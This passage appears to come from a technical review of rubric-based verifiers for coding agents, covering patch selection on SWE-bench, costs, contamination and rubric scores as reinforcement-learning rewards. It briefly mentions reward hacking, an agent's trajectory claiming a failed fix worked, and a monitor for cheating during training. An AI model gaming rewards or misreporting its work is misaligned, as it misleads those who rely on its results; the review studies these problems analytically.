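The AUC fell further, to 0.708, when the team counted only patches that shared less than a quarter of the reference patch's sequences. On the 198 tasks that had passing patches of both kinds, the AUCs were 0.885 and 0.759, so the gap isn't due to the two groups covering different tasks.

Overly specific criteria are a likely cause, particularly as the score gap was widest on the file-change axis. But some of the low scores may be deserved, because a patch that passes the tests in an unusual way might be more likely to contain a fault that the tests missed. Separating these explanations would require checking whether the unusual patches are correct.

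### Has the rubric agent seen the answer?

The developers' fixes for these tasks were public before Claude Sonnet 4.6 was trained. If the model memorized a fix, it can write criteria that describe that fix even without access to the project's history. The rubric scores would then agree well with the results of tests written for the fix, but this agreement would overstate how well the method works on new code.

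This is a realistic concern. In OpenAI's contamination tests, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that an Astropy fix changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django fix, including its line numbers, from only the task's identifier. Neither model wrote the Faros AI rubrics, but Opus 4.5 comes from the same company as Sonnet 4.6.

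The rubrics do more than check for a remembered fix. They distinguish differently written solutions from failures with an AUC of 0.763, whereas checking only for a remembered fix would do no better than chance. Memory may still have contributed. For example, the rubric for django-14122 includes `_meta_ordering`, the internal attribute that the reference patch uses. The agent could have remembered it from the fix or found it while reading Django's code.

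The coding systems may have seen the fixes as well. Passing patches from two of them, the one built on Claude Opus 4.5 and the 7-billion-parameter model, resembled the reference patches much more than passing patches from the other thirteen did. The average AUC was 0.819 without these two systems, almost the same as before, and 0.919 with only these two. The higher figure may have little to do with whether the systems had seen the fixes. With only these two, each task has one patch from the strongest system and one from the weakest, and when only one passes, it is usually the strongest system's.

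Gerek and colleagues suggest testing the method on tasks whose fixes appeared after the rubric writer and the judge were trained. Until someone does, 0.826 may be too high an estimate for a company's private code.

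## Choosing among several patches

Raghavendra and colleagues designed their rubrics mainly for choosing among several attempts at the same task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the coding agent K times on the same issue. A setting called temperature makes the model's choices vary, so the attempts differ.
2. Have the rubric agent write one rubric for the task. It does not see the patches.
3. Have the judge score each patch against that rubric.
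4. Submit the patch with the highest score and discard the rest.

### Rubrics against four other methods

Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with K = 16. Two models each made 16 attempts at every task. Qwen3-32B had up to 30 turns per attempt and Qwen3-Coder had 50. Five methods then chose from the same patches:

- Self-consistency compares the text of the diffs and picks the patch that is most similar, on average, to the other 15.
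- The patch classifier is GPT-5, which reads the issue and the patch and gives a score from 0 to 1. Despite its name, it had no training for this job, so it is a direct judge.
- For agent-written tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a test file for the issue. Each patch is then scored by running those tests.
- For patch similarity, Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes its own fix. GPT-5 rates each patch from 1 to 5 by how close it comes to that fix.
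- For rubrics, Sonnet 4.5 writes the criteria and GPT-5 judges each patch against them.

Methods can be compared by how much of the gap between random picking and an oracle they close. For Qwen3-Coder, rubrics close (54.2 − 39.6) / (65.6 − 39.6), or 56%, of that gap.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, Best@16 | Gap closed | Qwen3-Coder, Best@16 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picking | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
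| Self-consistency | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Agent-written tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Patch similarity | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Patch classifier | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Rubrics | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Oracle | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

Choosing patches by rubric worked best with both models. With Qwen3-Coder, it still led to a failing patch on 57 tasks where at least one attempt had passed. On another 172 tasks, all 16 attempts failed, so no selection method could have helped.

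The plain judge came second without access to the repository, ahead of two methods that explored it. So what an agent produces from its exploration seems to matter a great deal. Tests must run and give different results for good and bad patches. Patch similarity can mark down a correct fix that looks different from Sonnet 4.5's own, and it rewards patches that repeat Sonnet 4.5's mistakes.

### How much of the lead could be chance

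In their comparison of judges, Raghavendra and colleagues report a margin of about ±2.2 points for Best@16. This is close to one standard error for 500 tasks, √(0.54 × 0.46 / 500) ≈ 0.022, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The rubrics beat the patch classifier by 3.5 points with Qwen3-32B and 4.0 with Qwen3-Coder, but the two judges' 95% intervals overlap in both cases.

The evidence is somewhat stronger than the overlap suggests, because both methods chose from the same patches. The lead depends only on the tasks where one method picked a passing patch and the other did not. With Qwen3-Coder, rubrics led by 20 tasks. Suppose the methods' results differed on 100 tasks, with rubrics picking the passing patch on 60 and the other method on 40. Chance alone would typically shift the difference by about √100 = 10 tasks, so a lead of 20 would just reach the usual threshold for statistical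 significance. If the results differed on fewer tasks, the same lead would be stronger evidence.

With Qwen3-32B, the lead was only 17 or 18 of the 500 tasks. The same method led with both models, which is some evidence that the lead is real, but both were tested on the same tasks. The lead of 5.2 to 7.0 points over agent-written tests is less likely to be due to chance.

These calculations don't account for chance variation in how each rubric is written. As described earlier, two rubrics for the same task often rank its patches differently, so repeating the experiment with new rubrics would probably lead to different choices on many tasks, although the overall result might change little.

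### Why the winner is often overrated

A patch can score highest because it is good or because a mistake in the rubric or the judging raised its score, so picking the highest score selects for both quality and favorable mistakes. If 16 patches all deserve 0.70 and their scores have independent errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 0.08, the highest score will be about 0.84 on average.

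Giving full marks to wrong patches does the most damage on hard tasks, where wrong patches greatly outnumber correct ones. Suppose all correct patches get full marks, and so do 5% of wrong ones. If one attempt in ten is correct, 1,000 attempts produce 100 correct patches and 45 wrong ones with full marks. A verifier that picks at random among these 145 is right 69% of the time. If only one attempt in a hundred is correct, 10 correct patches and about 50 wrong ones get full marks, and the verifier is right only 17% of the time.

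More attempts can't raise these limits. They increase the chance that at least one patch is correct, but they also produce more wrong patches that the verifier might mistake for correct ones. A verifier's results can therefore level off while the oracle's keep rising.

A scoring error can change which patch is chosen only if it favors some patches over others. For example, a rubric that leaves out a requirement overrates every patch that violates it. Gerek and colleagues found that a new rubric changes a patch's score, but part of that change comes from the new rubric being stricter or more lenient toward every patch, which does not affect the choice. Errors that favor some patches are likely to matter more with strong agents, whose failing patches score close to their passing ones.

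### What selection costs

Each method that uses an agent has a fixed cost per task, for the agent's work, and a smaller cost for every patch it scores. These are Raghavendra and colleagues' averages:

| Method | Agent's work | Scoring one patch | Total for 16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | $0.245 | $0.003 | $0.293 |
| Agent-written tests | $0.499 | $0.001 | $0.515 |
| Patch similarity | $0.640 | $0.006 | $0.736 |

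Patch similarity is expensive partly because the agent had 50 steps in this comparison, as its fixes were too poor with 30. Even with 50 steps, patch similarity had a Best@16 of 36.6% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 40.6% for rubrics.

Writing the rubric accounts for 84% of the total cost of scoring 16 patches, so scoring a few more adds little. Gerek and colleagues, who used newer models in August and September 2026, report similar median costs of $0.25 per rubric and $0.005 per judgment. At Raghavendra's prices, writing three rubrics per task and averaging their scores would cost about $0.88. That might reduce selection errors, but it would cost more than any method in the table.

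The totals leave out the cost of making the 16 attempts. The total for tests also leaves out the cost of building the environment, which the benchmark supplied. For a private repository, building the environment could cost far more than the tests.

The money might also be better spent on a stronger coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 wrote a complete fix for $0.64 in the patch similarity method, and its fixes may well have been correct more often than the patches chosen from 16 Qwen3 attempts. The experiment compares verifiers fairly, but it doesn't show that selection is the cheapest way to get a correct patch.

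In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran the small model GPT-5.4 nano eight times per task and had a model compare the patches in pairs. With three votes per pair, the chosen patches resolved 76.2% of SWE-bench Verified at $1.10 per task. They cite 76.4% at $1.05 per task for Claude Opus 4.5. The settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that running a small model many times doesn't clearly save money.

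### Combining tests with other verifiers

Raghavendra and colleagues also combined rubric scores with the results of agent-written tests, which worked better than either method alone. The combination would cost about $0.81 per task for 16 patches if the two methods share nothing. It also needs a working environment, which rubrics alone don't need.

The idea came from *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Its 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. With 26 attempts per task, a perfect selector could resolve 64.4%. Choosing by tests resolved 43.7% and choosing by a trained classifier resolved 42.8%, and both methods stopped improving well before the 26th attempt. Combining the two methods raised this to 51.0%.

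On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so many patches tied. Some tests passed on the unfixed code, and others failed on the correct fix because of bugs in the tests. More rarely, a test passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. Jain and colleagues call such tests toxic, and on a small number of tasks they made up as much as 10% of the tests.

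The classifier had a different weakness, which was that it gave a lot of weight to the agent's own comments. The team found this by examining how it processed the agent's whole trajectory. In one failed attempt at a SymPy task, the passages it weighted most heavily included the agent's statement that the fix worked. But the trajectory also contained useful information, since a classifier trained on patches alone scored only 37.6%. Rubric judges aren't given the trajectory, so these comments can't mislead them, but they also can't use any real evidence in it.

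The combined method first keeps the patches that the classifier scores highest. It then drops any that do worse than the others on the project's existing tests, and adds two numbers for each of the rest:

combined score = number of new tests passed + classifier's score

The classifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so after the first step it only breaks ties. Here is an invented example in which the method keeps the classifier's top three patches, all of which do equally well on the existing tests:

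| Patch | Classifier's score | New tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 7 | 7.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 8 | removed |

The classifier first removes patch D, which passes the most tests, perhaps because one of the tests is toxic. The tests then rule out C, and the classifier chooses between A and B. Without the initial filter, the combined method scored 49.8% instead of 51.0%.

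Much of the gain came from existing tests. Adding only the existing tests to the classifier raised its result from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding the new tests brought it to 51.0%. Raghavendra and colleagues' test method scored patches by running only the test file that the agent had written. Their result therefore shows that rubrics beat newly written tests, but a team with a working environment could also run the project's existing tests. Running both would be a stronger alternative to rubrics, and it could also catch a patch like the one for astropy-8707, which had a high rubric score but left a file that Python could not load.

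Newer agents may write better tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) can measure this by checking whether a set of tests accepts correct patches and rejects incorrect ones. It has 82,579 patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. The benchmarks' official tests determine which patches count as correct, so any errors in those tests carry over to its labels.

The R2E-Gym design was still in use in September 2026, when Han, Jin and colleagues tried to reduce its token use with *LatentSift*. With the agent DeepSWE-Preview, making 16 attempts at a task took about 850,000 tokens, and choosing among them took about 1,050,000, mostly because the classifier had to read every trajectory. They replaced this first reading with a filter that reuses the coding model's internal states, recorded while it worked, and this cut verification tokens by 62%. Best@16 rose from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference of only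 four tasks.

### Behavioral features and simulated tests

Two other selectors from 2026 report large gains, but they were tested under conditions too different to rank them against rubrics.

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier for the coding platform OpenHands. Their rubric is a fixed list of 24 features that applies to every task. Thirteen describe the agent's behavior, such as misunderstanding the user or testing too little, and nine describe how the user responds. The other two distinguish technical failures with outside causes, such as network problems, from those caused by the agent's own earlier actions. Unlike a repository rubric, the list doesn't cover what a correct patch for a particular issue must do.

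The features serve mainly as training labels. OpenAI's o3 labelled about 150,000 pieces of work from real use of the platform. Only 4% also had a measure of success, which was how much of the agent's code survived in the final merged change. The classifier learned to predict both the features and success, and its predicted chance of success is the score used to choose among patches.

The classifier chose among eight attempts per task, four each from two strong models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, its choice passed 73.8% of the time (Best@8), compared with 57.9% for random picking and 63.6% for a classifier trained without the features. The gain of 15.9 points over random picking is about 4.7 points when measured across all 500 tasks. An oracle would resolve all 148 tasks, so the classifier closed 38% of the gap between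 random picking and a perfect choice.

Some of that gain may come from the classifier telling the two models apart. When it chose among four attempts by a single model, the gain was only 3.9 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.6 for Opus 4.5. A team that runs one model many times should expect gains closer to these.

The results also depended heavily on how the classifier was trained. A version trained only on benchmark tasks scored 49.2% with two attempts, 44.2% with four and 45.6% with eight, all well below random picking. A verifier that favors wrong patches can do worse when it has more patches to choose from.

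The same classifier can also reduce the number of attempts. The agent stops at the first attempt that scores above 0.5, or after eight attempts. This gained 17.7 points over picking an attempt at random and took 1.35 attempts on average. Scoring all eight brought no further benefit. Repository rubrics are less suited to this because they differ too much in strictness for a fixed threshold.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict test results without running the tests. For each patch, the model writes a simulated test report and then gives a verdict of pass or fail. The team had it judge each of eight patches three times and chose the patch with the highest average. This raised the share of tasks resolved from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier classifiers, choosing among attempts by the same agent, reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

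However, the SWE-World model is given the reference patch and the designated tests for every task. An open issue has neither, so the 68.2% doesn't measure how well the method would work in practice. Even with this help, its verdicts matched the real test results only 75.4% of the time, which shows how hard it is to predict what code will do by reading it.

The conditions behind the main results are as follows:

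| Source and method | Attempts per task | Tasks | Before selection | After selection | What the selector uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues, rubrics with Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 500 | 39.6% | 54.2% | Issue, rubric and patch |
| Jain and colleagues, tests and classifier | 26 | 500 | 34.4% | 51.0% | Issue, trajectory, patch and test results |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues, behavioral features | 8, from two models | 148 | 57.9% | 73.8% | Trajectory |
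| Sun and colleagues, simulated tests | 8 | 500 | 55.0% | 68.2% | Issue, patch, reference patch and designated tests |

A fair ranking would require every selector to choose from the same patches with the same information. Comparing shares of the gap closed would not be enough, because a correct patch is much easier to find when 15 of 16 attempts pass than when only one does, and the mix of easy and hard choices differs from agent to agent.

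### Selection with stronger agents

Raghavendra and colleagues tested selection only on attempts by two fairly weak models. Selection has less to gain when the agents are stronger. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one attempt per task from each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, which resolved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on average. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a verifier to choose among the patches raised this to 78.2%. Always choosing a correct patch when there was one would have reached 84.4%, so the verifier achieved 25% of the possible gain. It resolved only seven more tasks than always choosing Opus 4.5's patch.

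Sunkaraneni and colleagues did better with GPT-5.4 nano. A single attempt resolved 67.0% of tasks, and an oracle choosing among eight attempts resolved 79.0%. Their full method resolved 76.4%, closing 78% of that gap. Comparing patches in pairs may have helped, because scoring them one at a time often produces ties. In a related experiment on school mathematics problems, answers tied for the top score in 56% of cases with two answers and 93% with eight.

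With GPT-5.4 nano, a perfect selector would have added only 2.6 points to the system's score. On 89% of the tasks the system still failed, none of the eight attempts had passed. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised a perfect selector's score by 0.2 points.

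## Rubric scores as a training signal

Rubric scores can be used to select the best of an agent's attempts, but training on them might improve the agent itself. Raghavendra and colleagues suggested this use for their rubrics in January 2026. They trained models to write rubrics and classify patches, but did not train a coding agent on rubric rewards. The difficulties they foresaw included reward hacking and working out which of an agent's many steps had earned the reward.

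No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained a coding agent using rubrics that an agent wrote after exploring the repository, without seeing the fix or any test results. *Dockerless* comes close, but its verifier, described in the next section, is an agent that inspects the repository for each patch. In other studies, people wrote the criteria, the judge saw the reference patch, or tests supplied part of the reward.

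### Filtering what the agent imitates

The simplest way to train a model on an agent's attempts is to keep only the trajectories whose patches pass the tests and have the model imitate them. But the model also imitates any bad habits in those trajectories, such as repeating a failed command. It also learns nothing from any good work in the discarded trajectories, such as a script that reproduces the bug.

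Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, a study at ByteDance, improved the trajectories while the agent was still producing them:

1. The agent proposes several possible next actions, such as opening a file or running a command.
2. A judge gives each action 0 to 4 points on each of four criteria.
3. The agent carries out the action with the highest total and moves on to the next step.
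4. When the agent finishes, the tests run. The trajectory enters the training set only if its patch passes.

People wrote the four criteria, which the team calls rubrics. They carry equal weight and apply to every task. The judge assesses whether the action follows a standard workflow (run the existing tests, reproduce the bug, fix it, test again), yields useful information, builds on what the agent already knows, and avoids errors and repetition. The judge also sees the reference patch.

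In a second version, the judge compares stretches of five or seven steps, including their results. The team expected this to suit weaker judges, because the difference between two single actions is often too small to judge but grows over several steps.

The agent was Seed-OSS-36B, an open model. Each training set contained 500 trajectories, so the versions differ in the quality of their examples but not in the number. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

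| Training examples | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 28.0% |
| Passing trajectories, no judge | 36.6% |
| Judge chooses among 3 actions | 39.3% |
| Judge chooses among 5 actions | 42.6% |
| Judge chooses among 3 stretches of 7 steps | 40.2% |
| Judge chooses among 3 stretches of 5 steps | 40.5% |

All four versions with a judge beat filtering by tests alone. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the smallest gain could easily be chance, but the largest is 6 points, or 30 tasks. After training with five candidate actions, the agent made an avoidable error, such as opening a file that didn't exist, on 27.8% of tasks, compared with 32.7% after test-only filtering. It also took 32.0 steps per task instead of 35.2.

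It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the criteria, because the team did not test a judge that had the fix without the criteria or the criteria without the fix. A judge that knows the fix can favor actions that lead to the right file, regardless of the criteria. Using the fix this way is fair in training, where it is already known.

The judge could resolve 43% of the benchmark's tasks itself, far more than the agent it was guiding. To test whether the judge has to be the stronger model, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that had also learned from 500 trajectories by Claude Opus 4. This agent scored 48.0% at the start, 46.8% after test-only filtering and 50.6% after filtering with the judge. The team regards the 1.2-point fall as normal fluctuation, and if so, the 2.6-point rise is weak evidence too. Still, the result suggests that a weaker judge can be useful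 when it is given the answer.

### How GRPO uses a score

Imitation uses only the trajectories that survive the filter. Reinforcement learning also uses the poor ones, by making the decisions in them less likely. GRPO does this by comparing attempts at the same task:

1. The agent makes a group of attempts at one task, often eight.
2. Each rollout receives a reward, R.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
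4. It adjusts the model so that the text the agent wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and the text in rollouts with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A limit keeps each adjustment small.

Every step of a rollout gets the same advantage, so a sensible early step in a bad rollout loses ground along with the mistakes.

If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, as often happens with pass/fail rewards, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If each of G attempts passes with probability q, they all pass or all fail with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that 43% of groups of eight are uninformative when the agent passes one attempt in ten, and 66% when it passes one in twenty.

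Tests can fill some of this gap without a rubric. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI rewarded each rollout with the share of target tests it passed, or with 0 if it broke any existing test. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a very large open model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. They did not train a copy on pass/fail rewards for comparison, so it is unknown how much partial credit contributed.

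Partial credit from tests also requires tasks with several target tests. The median SWE-bench task has only one, so the share passed is either 0 or 1. On such tasks, a rubric could provide intermediate scores.

### Adding a rubric score to the test result

In *SWE-TRACE* (April 2026), Han and colleagues trained agents on planted bugs and combined test results with rubric scores. The language model MiniMax 2.5 wrote a rubric for each task, and the team fine-tuned another model to write similar ones. The rubrics apply to the agent's whole trajectory, not only to its patch. They cover which files and functions the agent should find, what kind of edit it should make, whether it works in a sensible order, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps.

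A trained scorer replaces the usual judge. It reads a trajectory and the rubric and returns a score, s, between 0 and 1. It learned from pairs of trajectories for the same task. In some pairs, one trajectory passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both were plausible and MiniMax 2.5 preferred one of them according to the rubric. For each pair, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

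Here s₊ is the score of the preferred trajectory and s₋ is the score of the other. The loss falls as s₊ rises relative to s₋. Adding 0.1 to both scores wouldn't change the loss, so the scorer learns how far apart the two scores should be, but a score of 0.7 has no fixed meaning by itself.

The reward depends on the tests first and the rubric second:

- a failing rollout earns (1 − g)s
- a passing rollout earns g + (1 − g)s

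The constant g lies between one half and 1. With g = 0.6, failing rollouts receive a reward between 0 and 0.4, and passing rollouts receive one between 0.6 and 1. A failing rollout therefore always receives a lower reward than a passing one, whatever its rubric score. The gap between them is at least 2g − 1, which is 0.2 here.

Suppose that all four attempts at a task fail, and the scorer gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their combined rewards have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.089:

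| Rubric score | Test-only reward | Test-only advantage | Combined reward | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.34 |

With the combined reward, the model moves toward the attempt that came closest, provided that the scorer is right about which one that was.

When some rollouts pass the tests, the test results dominate the training signal. Suppose the passing rollout has a rubric score of 0.5 and three failing ones have 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The passing rollout gets an advantage of 1.70, and the failing ones get −0.85, −0.57 and −0.28. The rubric affects how strongly training discourages each failing rollout, but training still discourages the one that scored 0.6, even though its rubric score is higher than the passing rollout's.

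Han and colleagues compared this reward with test-only rewards on two models, starting from the same checkpoint in each case:

| Tasks resolved, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| After training on tests only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| After training on tests and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |

Training with the combined reward beat test-only training by 2.7 points on the small model and 2.4 on the larger one, or 12 to 14 tasks each. Either difference could be due to chance, though both favor the combined reward. Most of the small model's lead exists because test-only training made it worse, while the combined reward improved it by only 1.1 points. Better examples for the initial fine-tuning had helped at least as much, adding 4.2 points to the small model and 2.8 to the larger one.

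Agents trained with the rubric also used about 10% fewer tokens per task, which is unsurprising because some criteria reward short, tidy trajectories. The comparison doesn't show whether the higher scores came from those criteria or from the ones about finding and editing the right code.

This method doesn't avoid the cost of building environments. The tests run for every rollout, and test results also helped to train the scorer.

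### How GRPO magnifies small errors

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores in a group are nearly equal. Suppose the four failing attempts had scored 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Their advantages would again be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, because GRPO measures each reward's distance from the group's mean in standard deviations. (In practice, a tiny constant is added to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it hardly matters here.) A difference of 0.03 would then move the model as much as a difference of 0.6 did before.

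Differences that small may be only judging noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.020 in Gerek and colleagues' tests. Changing g wouldn't help, because g scales every difference in an all-failing group by the same factor, which the division then cancels.

The same thing happens when every attempt passes. Test-only rewards give no training signal for these groups. With the combined reward, four correct rollouts that score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 get the same advantages as before, so training discourages two correct solutions, one of them strongly. The agent produces more of these groups as it improves.

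Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in *Before the Rollout Ends* and take two precautions. First, they subtract the group's mean from each reward but don't divide by the group's spread. If rubric scores were used directly as rewards, advantages would range from −0.015 to 0.015 in the closely scored group above and from −0.3 to 0.3 in the widely spaced group. Second, they discard a group if the judge sees no material difference between its rollouts, or if the scores on individual criteria differ too little.

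Some rubrics are much stricter than others, but GRPO removes this weakness. The same rubric scores every rollout in a group, so subtracting the group's mean score cancels any strictness that lowers all the scores equally. But a criterion that penalizes only some correct solutions still distorts the reward.

### Choosing actions with the trained scorer

Han and colleagues also used their scorer after training, to guide the agent during a rollout. At each step, the agent proposes several actions. The scorer rates the trajectory so far with each action added, and in the fastest setting the agent carries out only the best one. A softer version picks each action with a probability proportional to

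(the agent's own probability of choosing it) × e^(βu)

where u is the scorer's rating and β sets how much it counts. If the agent considers two actions equally likely, the ratings are 0.8 and 0.3, and β is 4, the better-rated action becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other.

They compared this with a single unguided attempt and with running several complete attempts in parallel and choosing one at the end:

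| Method | Qwen3-4B, resolved | Minutes per task | Qwen3-30B-A3B, resolved | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.9% | 18.7 | 63.5% | 22.4 |
| Several attempts in parallel | 40.2% | 54.1 | 69.9% | 63.8 |
| Scorer chooses actions | 40.7% | 31.6 | 71.2% | 36.5 |

The lead over parallel attempts is at most 1.3 points, which is too small to mean much. But the agent saves substantial time because it abandons a bad idea before spending dozens of steps on it.

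These results are hard to interpret because it's unclear which tests the rubric writer sees. In the team's formula, the model that writes the rubric receives the issue, the repository and the test suite, including when the agent is solving benchmark tasks. The text says that this model doesn't know the answer, but if the suite includes the designated tests, the rubric could reveal what they check and inflate the gains.

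### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

In December 2025, Shum and colleagues reported the case mentioned earlier, in which two classifiers were about equally good at selecting patches but one of them made training collapse. An invented example shows how this can happen. Four rollouts attempt a task, and only the first is correct:

| Rollout | Verifier A's score | Advantage | Verifier B's score | Advantage |
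|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | −0.37 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | −0.67 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | −0.67 | 0.10 | −1.72 |

Both verifiers rank the correct rollout first, so they are equally good selectors. But using verifier B's scores as the reward would reinforce two wrong solutions almost as much as the correct one. Including the test result in the reward reduces this problem. If Han and colleagues' reward were computed with g = 0.6 and verifier B's scores, only the correct rollout would have a positive advantage.

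The two real classifiers had AUCs of 0.764 and 0.669, and they also differed in calibration, which is how well their scores matched the actual odds of success. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups rollouts into bands by score and averages the gap between each band's mean score and its share of correct rollouts, giving larger bands more weight. For example, suppose 50 rollouts score 0.9 and 30 of them are correct, while another 50 score 0.3 and 15 are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15. The classifier that made training collapse had an error of 0.210, and the other had an error of 0.077.

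Shum and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for calibration. They conclude that a perfectly calibrated verifier's scores produce, on average, the same update as the true outcomes would. This can't be true in general, because calibration is useful only if the verifier can also tell good rollouts from bad ones. If half of all rollouts succeed, a verifier that gives every rollout 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but training on its scores teaches the model nothing.

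Their experiment doesn't separate the two properties, because the classifier that made training collapse was worse at both and had been trained on different data. Yao and colleagues argue that GRPO needs less than full calibration. A verifier may overrate every attempt at a task by the same amount, because GRPO subtracts the mean score, which removes the error. Only the differences between attempts have to be right. Rubric scores are unlikely to be fully calibrated, since a score of 0.8 is a share of points and not a probability, but they might meet this weaker condition.

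The team trained the final version of the classifier, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 trajectories, then used it to train a 30-billion-parameter agent. They added the classifier's score to a base reward of 1 if the patch passed the tests, 0 if it failed and −0.5 if the agent didn't finish. This agent resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. With the classifier's score as the only reward, the agent improved quickly at first but did less well by the end.

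On four other benchmarks, the agent trained on the classifier alone was about level with the one trained on tests alone, while one trained on a badly calibrated classifier did far worse:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
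| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Badly calibrated classifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

An execution-free verifier can therefore be good enough to use as a training signal. SWE-RM is not a rubric, though, and it needed test results for all of its training examples.

### Training on rubric scores without running tests

In the closest published test of rubrics as the only reward, from September 2026, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with rubrics that a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written in advance for each task. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote criteria to distinguish earlier attempts that had passed the tests from those that had failed, so it did not have to work out from the repository what a good solution would look like. The team kept a revised rubric only if its scores agreed better with the test results, and then tuned the rubric weights. Tuning alone raised agreement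 from 66.4% to 72.9% of held-out pairs.

During training, the agent stops after 40 steps, usually before it has finished. A judge scores the trajectory against the rubric without running any tests. The criteria mostly describe how the agent explores, edits and checks the code. One criterion for a scikit-learn task is that the agent should learn what it can from the source code when it can't run anything, instead of continuing to set up the environment.

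The team divided SWE-bench Verified into training, validation and test tasks in three different ways and averaged the results:

| Reward | Test tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 44.5% |
| Tests, learning from whole rollouts | 49.7% |
| Tests, learning from the first 40 steps | 49.8% |
| Rubric, first 40 steps only | 51.6% |

The rubric reward did at least as well as the tests. Its 1.9-point lead is less certain than it looks, because the team's error margins cover chance in the evaluation but not differences between training runs. Training with the rubric reward also used 52.7% fewer tokens. Rollouts were shorter, and the team discarded 9.9% of groups as uninformative, compared with 34.3% when tests supplied the reward. The token saving doesn't account for the tokens used in the earlier attempts or in writing the rubrics.

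The rubric scores and the tests agreed on which of two rollouts was better only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Surprisingly, such a noisy reward still worked. Random errors partly cancel out over many groups, and the team's precautions against near-ties probably helped. Some disagreements may not be errors, because a rollout that looks promising after 40 steps can still fail later.

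An earlier trial by the same team is more relevant to issues that have no tests. It used rubrics that a weaker model wrote without using test results for the task, and these gave too weak a signal to match training on tests. The team suggests that a stronger rubric writer might succeed. Their current method still needs a working environment for every training task, although it runs the tests before training rather than during it.

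Their selection experiments suggest that tied scores may be another problem with rubrics like those of Raghavendra and colleagues. Two or more attempts tied for the highest score on 57.2% of tasks when the model Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote such rubrics, and on 88.8% when Qwen3.6-27B wrote them. Tied attempts get the same advantage in training, so the model can't learn which of them is better. This is harmless if both are correct, but if a rubric gives full marks to a correct patch and a wrong one, training reinforces both equally. More capable rubric writers might produce fewer ties.

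### What one laboratory uses

*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team sets rewards in training. For repository tasks, the reward still comes from tests, together with a monitor that checks for cheating. The team uses rubrics where tests can't capture what people want.

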